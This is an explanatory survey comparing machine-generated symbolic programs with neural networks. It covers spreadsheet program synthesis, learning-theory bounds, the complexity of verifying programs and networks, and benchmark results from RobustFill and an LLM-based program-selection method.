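# Symbolic Programs versus Neural Approximation in Machine-Generated Programs

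## Two kinds of learned output: a program or a trained network

A computer system that learns from examples must produce a way to turn new inputs into outputs. One family of methods produces a *symbolic program*, a function in a programming language such as Python, which people can read and edit and a computer can run. The other produces a *neural approximator*, a neural network that generates the outputs directly. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to those in the examples. The weights store what the network has learned about the task.

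*Program synthesis* is the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. The specification can be a logical formula, but Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) point out in *RobustFill* that writing the formula is often harder than writing the program, so modern systems usually accept a few input-output examples instead. Many of them also search a *domain-specific language*, a small programming language for one kind of task. Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) explain in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* that such a language must be expressive enough for the tasks people really have but restricted enough to search. Their language for editing text can copy part of the input, print fixed text, join pieces, repeat a step and choose between cases, but it cannot work out which weekday a date falls on.

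Supporters say programs have three advantages over networks: they give right answers on a wider range of new cases, people can check them, and a learning system can build on them when learning the next task.

### From "Jane Smith" to "J. Smith"

Suppose a user has a column of full names and wants an initial and a surname. The user types two answers, "J. Smith" for "Jane Smith" and "O. Haddad" for "Omar Haddad", and leaves the rest to the computer. One line of Python does the job:

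`def short(name): return name[0] + ". " + name.split()[-1]`

The function takes the first character of the name, adds a full stop and a space, and adds the last word. (Python counts from 0, and -1 means the last item.) Microsoft Research's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* (2018) gives this three-part rule as the most general solution to a similar task in Excel.

A neural network for the same job converts the name's characters into numbers and produces the output one character at a time, each time picking the character to which it assigns the highest probability. Two pairs are far too few to train a network from scratch. An engineer would either collect thousands of pairs for this task or, as Devlin and colleagues did, train a network on many different text-editing tasks and then feed it the user's examples together with each new name. Either way, no line in the network states the rule "take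 the last word".

If both are given "Mary Ann Jones", the program returns "M. Jones", and a person who reads Python can work that out without running it. The same reader can predict that the program will wrongly shorten "Ludwig van Beethoven" to "L. Beethoven" and turn "Cher" into "C. Cher". What the network does with a three-part name depends on its training data. If that data contained only two-word names, the network might return "M. Jones", "M. Ann Jones" or something garbled, and the practical way to find out is to test it on three-part names and any other kinds of name someone thinks of. However, a network trained on a large part of the internet, where Beethoven's name appears many times, may well keep the "van", which the one-line program always drops.

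A user who next wants to sort the column by surname can copy `name.split()[-1]` out of the program and reuse it as a named function. Extracting the equivalent part of a network is much harder. Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021), in *Neurosymbolic Programming*, write that it is nearly impossible to assign responsibility for a network's capabilities to specific layers. Engineers do reuse networks by copying whole layers with their weights frozen and training new layers on top, but they don't know exactly what the copied layers do.

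### Many programs fit the same examples

The one-line program has close relatives that agree with it on both of the user's examples and disagree elsewhere.

| What follows the initial | "Jane Smith" | "Mary Ann Jones" | "Ludwig van Beethoven" | "Cher" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last word: `name.split()[-1]` | J. Smith | M. Jones | L. Beethoven | C. Cher |
| second word: `name.split()[1]` | J. Smith | M. Ann | L. van | error |
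| all after the first space: `name.split(" ", 1)[1]` | J. Smith | M. Ann Jones | L. van Beethoven | error |

All three are short and readable, and the first and second differ only by a minus sign. Which one is right depends on what the user wanted, and two-word names don't show that.

In *Formula by Example*, Hurst (2025) used an Excel feature that writes a formula from a few typed answers to extract people's initials. Excel proposed `=LEFT([@Name]) & MID([@Name], FIND(" ", [@Name]) + 1, 1)`, which joins the first character to the character after the first space. For "Mary Ann Jones" that gives "MA", which leaves out the surname. Hurst advises users to check the formula against every entry the column could hold before they accept it. A reader who knows the three functions can spot this problem by reading the formula.

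Even in a small language, the number of programs that fit a set of examples is enormous. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, describes the method behind Flash Fill, the Excel feature that completes a column from examples. The method represents the wanted output as a graph, with a node at each position between characters and at both ends, and an edge for each stretch of text. "J. Smith" has eight characters, so its graph has 9 nodes and 36 edges, and there are 128 ways to cut the text into consecutive pieces. Each edge lists all the ways to produce its piece. "Smith" could be the last word, the second word, the text after the space, or the fixed text "Smith". For an extension that can also look things up in tables, Gulwani and colleagues found that one problem typically had about 10^20 fitting expressions.

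A second example shrinks the set, because the synthesiser keeps only programs that fit both examples. "Omar Haddad" eliminates every program that prints a fixed "Smith". The synthesiser has to guess among the remaining programs, so it ranks them by simplicity, favouring programs that have fewer pieces and that copy from the input instead of printing fixed text. It can also run all the remaining programs on every row of the spreadsheet and highlight the rows where their outputs differ, such as "Mary Ann Jones" in the names above. The user doesn't need to read any code for this check.

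A generated program can give the right answers for the wrong reason. Gulwani describes a colleague, Ben Zorn, who wanted to count visits to web pages in a folder called "pictures" and gave the tool a few examples. The results were correct, but when Gulwani looked at the program, it didn't contain the word "pictures". It selected every address with six slashes, and in that list only the picture pages had six. A page at the same depth in another folder would have been counted too. Reading the program revealed the problem, though it took a close look by the tool's inventor.

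A program that fits the examples it was given can still fail on new inputs. In *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction*, Lee, Koo and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o mini write 32 programs for each of a set of text-editing tasks, based on one worked example per task, and discarded the programs that failed the example. In one task, the example extracted "Belgium" from a conference listing. Some of the programs that fit it returned "OR" instead of "USA" for a conference in Corvallis, Oregon, because that listing had a state where they looked for a country. On 119 tasks, a randomly chosen fitting program got all four remaining cases right 66.6% of the time. GPT-4o mini did slightly better, at 72.3%, when asked for the answers directly, and the stronger GPT-4.1 reached 85.7%. On 149 Python programming tasks, a random fitting program did better than direct answers, scoring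 70.6% compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o mini and 59.7% for GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the text-editing tasks relying on knowledge of the world and the Python tasks on step-by-step computation, which seems right.

These figures somewhat overstate the everyday risk, because Lee and colleagues kept only tasks for which some fitting programs were right and others were wrong. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) report a lower rate on ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver must work out a transformation from a few pairs of coloured grids. About 9% of the programs that reproduced the example grids gave a wrong answer on the test grid. A vote among the fitting programs would correct roughly half of those failures.

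### A neural network can write the program

The dispute between programs and networks concerns the output, whichever kind of system produced it. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, a neural network wrote the programs. A language model is a network trained to continue text, which includes program code. It can write the one-line function above when asked for a rule that turns "Jane Smith" into "J. Smith", or produce "J. Smith" directly when asked for the shortened name. The model uses the same weights for both requests, but the first gives the user a function that runs without the network and returns the same result every time, while the second gives the user a single answer.

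Excel now offers both outputs. Formula by Example, the feature that Hurst tried, leaves an ordinary formula in the column. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* describes a cell that sends an instruction and some data to a language model and displays the reply. Microsoft warns that such a cell may show different results over time for the same inputs, and it recommends ordinary formulas wherever accuracy or reproducibility matters. It recommends the language model for summarising customer comments or judging their tone, tasks for which nobody has a good one-line formula.

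The two also differ in how much computation they need to run. When Lee and colleagues had the model answer directly, it took 476 calls, one for each of the four cases in each of 119 tasks. Using the model only to settle disagreements between candidate programs took 131 calls, in addition to the less demanding work of writing the candidates, and raised the share of fully solved tasks to 93.3%. Once a program has been chosen, running it requires no further calls.

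### Flash Fill, imitation networks and code-writing models

Devlin and colleagues trace automatic program generation to work by Waldinger and Lee in 1969. It reached ordinary office workers much later, through a spreadsheet tool by Gulwani. Gulwani had studied online help forums where spreadsheet users gave examples of what they wanted and experts replied with a formula, often after several rounds over several days. The tool replaced the expert, and on a collection of over 100 problems it averaged less than a tenth of a second per round and never needed more than four rounds. Microsoft shipped the work as Flash Fill in Office 2013, according to Microsoft Research's *Flash Fill (Excel feature in Office 2013)*. People designed its language, search and ranking by hand, and it used no neural network.

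Around the same time, other researchers were training networks to imitate algorithms without writing them out. The Neural Turing Machine of 2014, a network with a memory it could read and write, learned to copy and sort lists. The Neural GPU of 2015 learned to multiply long binary numbers. In *Neuro-Symbolic Program Synthesis* (2016), Parisotto, Mohamed and colleagues wrote that such networks needed a lot of computation and were hard to train, and that each task needed its own network. They added that people could hardly interpret what a network had learned or verify that it was correct. They trained a network to write programs instead, and a year later Devlin and colleagues compared the two approaches on Flash Fill problems.

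Those networks were small and generated programs in small languages. Their successors, language models trained on huge collections of public code, write in general-purpose languages. Chaudhuri's survey *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* describes the most recent step as agents that run their own code and use the results to revise it. Many systems also combine symbolic code and neural parts in a single program.

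Papers use these terms inconsistently, so readers can easily mistake a result for its opposite. Devlin and colleagues use "neural program induction" when a network predicts the output directly and "neural program synthesis" when it writes a program. *Hierarchical Neural Program Synthesis* (2023) still uses "induction" for mimicking behaviour. In papers on ARC, "induction" has the opposite meaning. Li and colleagues use it for writing the function first, and they call predicting the answer directly "transduction". *Type-driven Neural Programming by Example* (2020) criticizes the "competing definitions". Lee and colleagues add "transductive program synthesis", in which the system writes programs but looks at the test inputs while choosing among them. The phrase "direct prediction" avoids this confusion.

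### Three claims that can come apart

Surveys tend to list the advantages of programs together, but each advantage needs its own evidence. Chaudhuri and colleagues are careful to call them potential benefits.

The claim about generalisation is that programs stay correct on *out-of-distribution* cases, which differ in kind or size from those the system learned from. Chaudhuri argues that a program with a loop handles data of any length by construction. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model proposes programs and a computer runs them to select the best. The paper reports that the chosen programs often work on inputs far longer than any in training. However, a program applies the same rule to every new case, so it generalises correctly only if the rule is right. The name-shortening function, for example, can handle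 a surname of three hundred letters but has trouble with a surname of two words.

Auditability is the extent to which a person can tell from an output what it will do, including where it will fail. An output can generalise well without being auditable. *More on Formula by Example* (Solodkin, 2023) explains that Flash Fill finds a program but puts only the finished text into the cells, so users cannot inspect the rule. Formula by Example builds on the same technology and shows the formula. Auditability also does not guarantee accuracy. Chaudhuri describes a short program that detects when two laboratory mice are sniffing each other, chiefly by checking whether they are close together. A biologist can read and criticise the program, but its accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a neural network on the same data.

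The remaining claim is that a system can learn from the programs it writes. After solving the name task, a system could store "last word" as a named function for later programs, which researchers call *library learning*, or it could run the program on ten thousand other names and train a network on the results. Both uses depend on a *verifier*, a procedure that checks outputs automatically. The user's two examples are a weak verifier because the second-word version would also pass, and every later program that called it would have the same fault. Networks can also learn from their own checked answers, so an experiment supports this claim only if it shows that a system gains more from keeping the program than from keeping the correct answers alone.

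## What theory says about learning and checking programs

Three short programs fitted both examples in the name task but gave different outputs for other names. Learning theory can be used to calculate how many examples it takes to eliminate the wrong programs. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, covers the later task of checking an existing program or network. The results on learning favour short programs, provided that a method better than brute force finds them, but programs have much less of an advantage in checking than their supporters tend to assume.

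### How many examples a short program needs

A program that is often wrong is unlikely to pass many tests. If it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of all cases, the chance that it gets all of m independent examples right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). For instance, a program that is wrong one time in twenty has about a 0.6% chance of getting a hundred examples right.

A learner that tries many programs gives many bad ones a chance to get lucky. If a program is a string of L characters from an alphabet Σ, there are at most |Σ|^L programs, where |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. The chance that at least one bad program passes is at most the sum of the separate chances, |Σ|^L · e^(−εm). The learner picks a small risk of failure δ that it can accept, sets the sum equal to δ and solves for ε:

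ε = [L log|Σ| + log(1/δ)] / m

The logarithms are natural ones. The argument goes back to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984.

The learner doesn't know L in advance, so it tries all programs of one character, then all programs of two, and stops at the first one that fits every example. To cover this, Singhal and colleagues divide the risk δ among the possible lengths and give length L a share of 6δ/(π²L²). The shares add up to δ. After some rounding up, they get the final bound. If the shortest correct program has L characters, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's program has an error on new cases of at most

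[L log|Σ| + log(2L²/δ)] / m

For a program of 100 characters in the 128-character ASCII alphabet, with δ = 0.05, the first term is 485 and the second is 13, for a total of 498. With 100,000 examples, the error is at most 0.5%. With 200 examples, the bound is 250%, which guarantees nothing. For yes-or-no questions, the bound is worthless below about 1,000 examples, because a coin flip already gets half of them right.

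A smaller language needs fewer examples. The one-line name-shortening function has 57 characters, and the bound requires about 5,800 examples to reduce its error to 5%. If a domain-specific language with 20 building blocks can express the same rule using ten of them, about 770 examples are enough. With the user's two examples, the bound guarantees nothing about the error in either language, so a tool like Flash Fill depends on its designers' ranking of the programs that fit.

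The bound holds only if a correct program exists in the language, the examples contain no errors, and the new cases come from the same source as the examples. The last condition matters most for the claim that programs generalise better. If every example is a two-word name, the faulty rule "take the second word" will fit even a million of them, and the bound correctly implies that it will do well on further two-word names. But the bound doesn't cover names like "Mary Ann Jones". The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim about out-of-distribution cases, which needs separate evidence.

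The argument also depends only on the number of candidates, not on the fact that they are programs. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, and the same calculation requires more than 11 million examples before it gives any guarantee. Networks of that size often do well with far fewer, so a large count shows only that this argument can't rule out a large error.

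### Why blind search fails

The bound assumes that the learner can find the shortest program that fits. If it draws strings of L characters at random, each draw produces a particular program with probability 1/|Σ|^L, so the learner needs about |Σ|^L attempts on average. Trying the strings in order takes just as many in the worst case. For a program of ten ASCII characters, Singhal and colleagues put the number of candidates at about 1.2 × 10^21. A computer that tested a billion per second would need about 37,000 years to test them all. For 100 characters, the number of candidates has 211 digits.

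Several strings may do the same job, which shortens the search, but each extra character still multiplies the work by 128. The computer must also run every candidate on the examples, and some candidates never finish, so the search has to stop each run after a fixed time.

### What gradient training misses

Training a neural network avoids this search. For each weight, the training procedure calculates a gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. It averages the gradients over a batch of examples and moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. This works well when a slightly better network makes slightly fewer mistakes.

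Singhal and colleagues analyse a task where that isn't the case. Someone secretly chooses k positions in a string of n bits, and the string is labelled "odd" or "even" depending on the number of ones in those positions. This labelling rule is called a parity, and a program for it takes one line once the positions are known. But any two different sets of k positions give the same label on exactly half of all strings. A rule with nine of ten positions right is therefore no more accurate than a coin flip, and averages over examples give almost no indication that it is close.

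From this they derive a lower bound on the number of fresh examples, of the order of

√C(n,k) / 2^b

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions from n, and b is the number of bits to which the procedure rounds each gradient. The bound applies to any procedure of the type studied that has at least a 5/6 probability of reducing the error to 25% or less, whichever positions are secret.

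The proof treats each rounded gradient as a message of b bits about one example. A known simulation replaces q such messages with roughly q·2^b questions about averages over the data, and the accuracy of the answers also depends on q·2^b. A successful learner could tell parity labels from coin flips, which takes at least about C(n,k)/(q·2^b) questions at that accuracy, because the possible parities share nothing that a single question could detect. So (q·2^b)² must be at least about C(n,k), and taking the square root gives the bound.

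For n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 1.7 × 10^13 possible sets, and the square root of that number is about 4.2 million. Ignoring a constant factor that the theorem doesn't specify, gradients rounded to 8 bits require about 16,000 fresh examples, and gradients rounded to 16 bits require about 63. At 22 bits the figure falls below one, because 2^22 is also about 4.2 million. The bound is therefore trivial at 22 bits or more, and engineers often train networks with 32-bit numbers.

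The theorem also covers only procedures that change one weight at a time and take a fresh example for every gradient. Ordinary training changes all the weights together and reuses examples. If the procedure received the gradients of all the weights for each example, b would have to include all of those bits and would exceed 22 even for a small network. Networks trained in the usual way failed on this parity task in the experiments by Singhal and colleagues, but the theorem doesn't prove that they had to fail.

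Parity is easy to learn by solving linear equations. Each labelled string gives one equation with an unknown for each position, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Slightly more than 100 examples usually determine all 100 unknowns, and a laptop can solve the equations in a moment. The difficulty comes from learning from averaged gradients. A learner that guesses the labels are a parity can avoid this difficulty by writing a program to solve the equations, but that leaves open how it arrives at the guess.

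### Proposing programs and testing them

In the system that Singhal and colleagues built, a language model writes k candidate programs from the training examples alone. The system then selects the candidate that makes the fewest mistakes on separate validation examples.

Their guarantee depends on p, the probability that a proposal has an error of at most ε. All k proposals miss that target with probability (1 − p)^k. If k is large enough to bring this down to δ/2, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen program has an error of at most

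ε + 2√(log(4k/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of validation examples. The square-root term is a penalty for choosing on limited evidence, since a mediocre program may look better than a good one on a small sample.

The number of proposals the learner needs depends on p, the probability that a proposal from the system is good, rather than on the |Σ|^L of blind search. When p is small, the learner needs about log(2/δ)/p proposals, however long the program is. If p is 1% and δ = 0.05, it needs 368. With only five proposals, the number Singhal and colleagues used, the model must already have at least a 52% chance of writing a good program on each try.

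With the five candidates and 100 validation examples they used, the penalty is large, about 0.35 at δ = 0.05. Even if one candidate is perfect, the formula guarantees only 65% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gets 50%. Reducing the penalty to 0.05 would take about 4,800 validation examples. Adding candidates has little effect by comparison, as going from five to 368 raises the penalty from 0.35 to 0.45.

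The guarantee is better when the chosen program makes no mistakes on the validation examples. The counting argument for short programs then applies to five candidates instead of 128^100 and limits the error to log(5/0.05)/100, or about 4.6%. The program's length no longer matters, because the five candidates were fixed before anyone looked at the validation examples. A team that tested five trained networks on the same 100 examples would get the same guarantee.

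So testing on held-out examples doesn't favour programs over networks. The advantage of programs here comes from the proposer, a language model trained on human code, which may put a high probability on the right program given a few examples. No theorem gives this probability, p, for a new task. Singhal and colleagues expect it to fall as programs get longer or less like the code the model was trained on.

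### No tool can check every program

Held-out tests estimate how often a program fails on typical cases, but an auditor may need to know whether it can ever fail in a particular way. For programs in a general-purpose language, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, severely limits how much a computer can help answer that question.

Rice's theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, not its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a tool could always tell whether a program returns "yes" for some input. Take any program P and write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result and then returns "yes". The new program returns "yes" exactly when P finishes. The tool could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, which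 Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Many particular programs can still be checked despite the theorem. Anyone who knows Python can see that the name-shortening function always finishes, and a tool can easily determine whether a program's text contains a loop. Practical checking tools avoid the theorem's limit by sometimes giving a false alarm, missing a fault or giving no answer. But being written in Python isn't enough to make a generated program checkable.

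An ordinary feed-forward network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers. It always finishes after the same number of steps, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. For these networks, unlike for Python programs in general, an algorithm can decide whether any input in a given range can produce an output in a given range, though it may take an impractically long time.

### Checking a neural network

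Many networks consist of ReLU nodes, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Specifying which nodes are "on" and which are "off" reduces the whole network to linear equations and inequalities, which computers solve efficiently. But n nodes have up to 2^n combinations of on and off.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP problem is quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest NP problems. No known method solves any of them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most researchers believe there isn't one.

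The proof turns a logical formula into a network. True becomes 1 and false becomes 0. "Not x" becomes 1 − x, and a clause such as "x or y or z" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z), which a single ReLU node can compute. The network adds up the values of all the clauses. With n clauses, its output can reach n exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies them all. A fast way to check which outputs the network can produce would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether such a formula can be satisfied, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

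The original proof by Katz and colleagues had gaps. A network's inputs can be any numbers, so the proof added nodes that were supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, show that those nodes also allow other values. They use nodes that compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ instead, which is zero only at 0 and 1. They also supply a missing argument that a solution is always short enough to check quickly. With these repairs the result holds, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights take only three values, one negative, one positive and zero. However, the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU nodes stays below a fixed limit.

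NP-completeness describes the worst case, and actual networks can be easier. Katz and colleagues tested their method on 45 prototype networks for avoiding collisions between unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, which gives about 2 × 10^90 combinations of active and inactive nodes. The method delays splitting into cases for as long as possible, and it could ignore many of the nodes. The researchers used it to prove several properties, including that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was close enough and on a collision course. Few Python programs come with such a proof, but these networks are tiny compared with a modern language model.

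Networks lose their advantage over programs when their inputs can have any length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, that read a text and accept or reject it. The problem is to decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one text. No algorithm can always do this for the idealised transformers that theorists usually study, just as none can for Python programs. This remains true even if the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only slowly with the length of the text.

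An algorithm can answer the question under either of two restrictions. The first is a limit on the length of the text. The problem is then NP-complete or harder, depending on how the limit is written down. The second is storing every number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. The problem is then, in general, at least as hard as any in NEXPTIME, a class where even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. Sälzer and colleagues conclude that complete automatic checking of such transformers is impractical. Methods that sometimes give no answer remain possible.

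### Explaining a single decision

People who audit a system often ask for the reason behind one decision, such as a rejected application. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer such questions for three types of yes-or-no classifier: decision diagrams, linear models and ReLU networks. A decision diagram works like a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and never tests the same feature twice on one path. Decision trees are a special case. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and compares the total with a threshold.

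In one of their examples, a journal rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which is enough for rejection whatever else the paper contains. An author might also ask what the smallest change is that would get the paper accepted, or how likely papers with certain features are to be accepted. In the table, "fast" means that a polynomial-time method exists.

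| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts settle the decision? | fast | fast | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that settles it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some facts fixed, how many possible cases get a "yes"? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

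No fast method is known for any of the labelled problems. For a co-NP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

The network is never easier than the other two, which fits the common view that networks are hard to interpret. The linear model also consists entirely of numerical weights, and is itself a neural network without hidden layers. Yet finding the smallest set of facts that settles a decision is fast for the linear model and NP-complete for a decision tree, which many people would call the most readable of the three. For a linear model, a computer can rank the features by how strongly they support the decision and take them from the top. Counting is easier for the tree, because a computer can work upwards from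 the leaves and add up the cases at each branch.

Barceló and colleagues prove that some questions about neural networks are hard to answer by showing that a network can imitate any logical formula, for which those questions are already hard. For example, counting the cases in which a formula is true is #P-complete whether the formula is written in symbols or as network weights. Explanations of what would have to be different for a decision to change can also be hard to find for symbolic classifiers. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that, even when the classifier is a known logical formula, some types of explanation are NP-hard to find (at least as hard as an NP-complete problem) once features can take more than two values. Some of these questions can be answered quickly for decision trees.

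The difficulty also depends on whether the question concerns a single decision or an average over all decisions. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, look for sets of features that settle a decision with at least a chosen probability, and from which no feature can be dropped. For a single decision, finding such a set is NP-hard even with a decision tree. If the probability is averaged over all decisions, finding one takes only polynomial time. Adding a feature never lowers the average, so a computer can start with all the features and try dropping them one by one. This method fails for a single decision because adding a feature can lower the probability.

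The averaged version is also fast for neural networks if the average is taken over a fixed dataset. It helps show what a network generally relies on, but the guarantee covers only the cases in the dataset, so it can't rule out a rare failure elsewhere.

Barceló and colleagues study how much work a computer must do, in the worst case, to analyse a model. They don't claim to measure how well people understand it. A computer can easily analyse a decision tree with a million branches, which is far too large for a person to read, while a short Python function can be easy to read but hard for a computer to analyse.

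### Easy checking comes from a restricted language

Whether a computer can check a program or model depends on what that kind of program or model can express. No complete checking tool can exist for unrestricted Python or idealised transformers. Logical formulas and ReLU networks can be checked in principle, but doing so is hard in the worst case. Most of the questions in the table can be answered quickly for decision diagrams and linear models, although the first are written as flowcharts and the second as lists of weights.

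Restricting the language can make a program much larger, as parity shows. In Python, the parity of 100 bits takes one short line. A decision tree has to test every bit on every path, so it needs 2^100 leaves, far too many to store. A decision diagram needs only 199 tests, because it can merge paths and track only whether the count so far is odd or even. It gives fast answers, like the table, but is small enough to store. Other rules can't be expressed in a restricted language at all, as with weekdays in Gulwani's text-editing language.

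A restricted language also makes learning easier, because fewer programs can fit the examples by luck. An engineer who needs guarantees therefore has good reason to ask for a decision tree or a loop-free formula instead of free-form Python, as researchers have done for programs that control simulated robots and games. An engineer who must use a network can keep it small and limit the length of its inputs. If the task needs the full power of Python, the realistic options are to test the program, read it, or prove the properties that matter.

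## Recovering a hidden rule from 200 examples

The bounds don't determine how often a real system finds the right program. To measure that, researchers give the same examples to a system that writes a program and a system that predicts outputs directly, then test both on new cases.

### RobustFill: two networks and 205 spreadsheet tasks

Devlin and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in 2017 with RobustFill. They built two nearly identical networks, one that read a few examples and wrote a program in a small text-editing language, and another that read the same examples plus a new input and wrote the output directly. Only a few hundred real tasks were available, so they trained both networks on artificial ones. They drew random programs from the language, made up inputs that each program could handle, and ran the programs to get the outputs. The program-writing network trained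 on 256 million random programs in about a day.

The test had 205 tasks from real Excel spreadsheets, with ten examples each. The networks received four examples and had to get all of the other six right. The program writer solved 81% of the tasks and the direct network 53%.

Most of that lead came from checking programs against the examples. The program writer produced its 100 most probable programs, and the system ran them on the four examples and kept the most probable one that reproduced all four. When the system used only the most probable program, the two networks scored about the same. With a slightly stronger version of the program writer, about half of these top programs failed on the examples the network had just been given. The direct network's output can't be checked this way because it is an answer for one row and can't be run on the others.

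The size of the lead also depends on the scoring method. The direct network got some but not all of the six rows right on 33% of the tasks, compared with less than 10% for the program writer, whose programs tended to be entirely right or entirely wrong. Counting the share of correct rows instead of fully solved tasks cut the lead to about 10 points. Devlin and colleagues suggest that users who want to fill a whole column should care about fully solved tasks, while those who want suggestions cell by cell might prefer the share of correct rows.

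A program could pass the check and still have the wrong rule. One task was to reformat international phone numbers, and its four visible examples had the country codes 32, 44, 90 and 44. The chosen program took the first two digits as the country code, so it turned the American number +1 617 225 2121 into 16.617.225.2121.

With a better network and a wider search, the program writer reached 92%. Excel's hand-built Flash Fill also scored 92%, though its developers had worked on these same tasks. One or two typos in the examples were enough to break Flash Fill, but each typo lowered the neural systems' scores by only about two points, whether they wrote programs or produced the outputs directly. Their tolerance for typos therefore came from training on noisy examples.

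### Thirteen rules, 200 examples each

RobustFill's networks had to learn their small language from scratch. Singhal and colleagues instead used GPT-5-Thinking, a language model from 2025 that could already write Python. They had described an early version of the method in *LLM-ERM* (Singhal, Malach and colleagues, 2025).

Each of the 13 tasks has a hidden rule that gives a yes-or-no answer. The main results use inputs 100 symbols long, 200 labelled examples and a large set of new cases (10,000 for the trained networks). In four tasks, the rule is the parity of all the bits, the first half, three secret positions or ten secret positions. Two depend on whether the string contains a certain eight-bit pattern. Three depend on whether the string is a palindrome, whether two kinds of brackets are correctly nested (Dyck-2), or whether a 100-digit number is prime. Another applies a local rule to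 every bit and its neighbours, then takes the parity. The remaining three are a shifted version of the prime task, CycleCount, and the parity of the output of SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input.

For example, in the task with ten secret positions, the system puts 100 of the examples into a prompt and holds back the other 100 for validation. The prompt asks for a concise Python function and describes the inputs as binary strings with binary labels, but doesn't mention parity.

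GPT-5-Thinking can write and run code before it answers. In a published record of its reasoning on a 50-bit version of the task, it tried simple rules first, then treated the labels as linear equations and solved for the ten positions. This is a little harder at 100 bits, because 100 random equations in 100 unknowns have a unique solution only about 29% of the time. Usually two or four candidate sets remain. A false candidate typically contains about 50 positions and the true one contains ten, so the right one can be found by preferring short programs.

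The system then runs the function on the 100 validation examples and stops if it makes no mistakes. A parity over the wrong positions has only about a one in 10^30 chance of getting them all right. If there are mistakes, the system prompts the model again, up to five times, without including feedback on the errors. If no candidate is perfect, it returns the one with the fewest validation errors.

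*Revisiting ERM in the LLM Era* (Galanti, 2026) gives the scores for all 13 tasks. The table shows the percentage of new cases each method got right on seven of them. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many decision trees. The third column is for networks with about a billion weights, initially random, and the fourth is for networks of similar size that had already been trained on text and code.

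| Hidden rule | XGBoost | Network trained from scratch | Fine-tuned language model | Chosen program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of ten secret bits | 49.3 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 100 |
| First eight-bit pattern | 50.6 | 51.5 | 61.5 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 83.6 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 100 |
| Dyck-2 | 49.7 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Prime number | 61.8 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 100 |
| Shifted prime number | 59.3 | 53.6 | 58.7 | 80.6 |
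| Parity of SHA-256 | 50.3 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 50.1 |

The chosen programs were perfect on ten of the 13 tasks and scored 96.9% on CycleCount. The fine-tuned models scored close to 50% on most tasks, even though Singhal and colleagues picked the models' training settings by performance on the test cases, which gave them an unfair advantage.

The early version of the method was less reliable. At length 100, its programs for Dyck-2 scored only 80.1%, and the task combining a local rule with parity took 27 attempts.

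### Asking the same model for labels

The table compares GPT-5-Thinking with much smaller networks, so it can't show on its own that the programs caused the difference in results. A network that starts from random weights has only the 200 examples to learn from, while GPT-5-Thinking was trained on a large share of public code and mathematics. A fairer test gives GPT-5-Thinking the same tools and asks it to label each new case instead of writing a program.

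When asked for labels, the model scored 79% on the parity of ten secret bits, 51% on the first pattern task and 59% on Dyck-2, but it scored 100% on all three when asked for programs. The label scores are imprecise because this kind of test, as the paper describes it, uses only 100 new inputs per task. Random guessing would score 59 or more out of 100 about 4% of the time, so the Dyck-2 score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

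The two methods in this comparison still differ in more than their output. The program method gets up to five attempts and a validation check, while the label method gets one attempt per case. The label method has a small advantage in the set-up the paper describes, because its prompt contains all 200 examples. On the parity task, the extra attempts could account for much of the gap. If each label were the majority vote of five independent attempts, accuracy would rise from 79% to about 93%. The same vote would raise accuracy only to about 67% on Dyck-2 and 52% on the pattern task, so something else must contribute to the gap on those two tasks.

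The most likely explanation is that the model can answer a request for a label without finding a rule. It had the tools to write a program, test it on the examples and use it to get the label, and it may often have done this on the parity task. If each call either found the rule or guessed, a score of 79% means about 58% of the calls found it.

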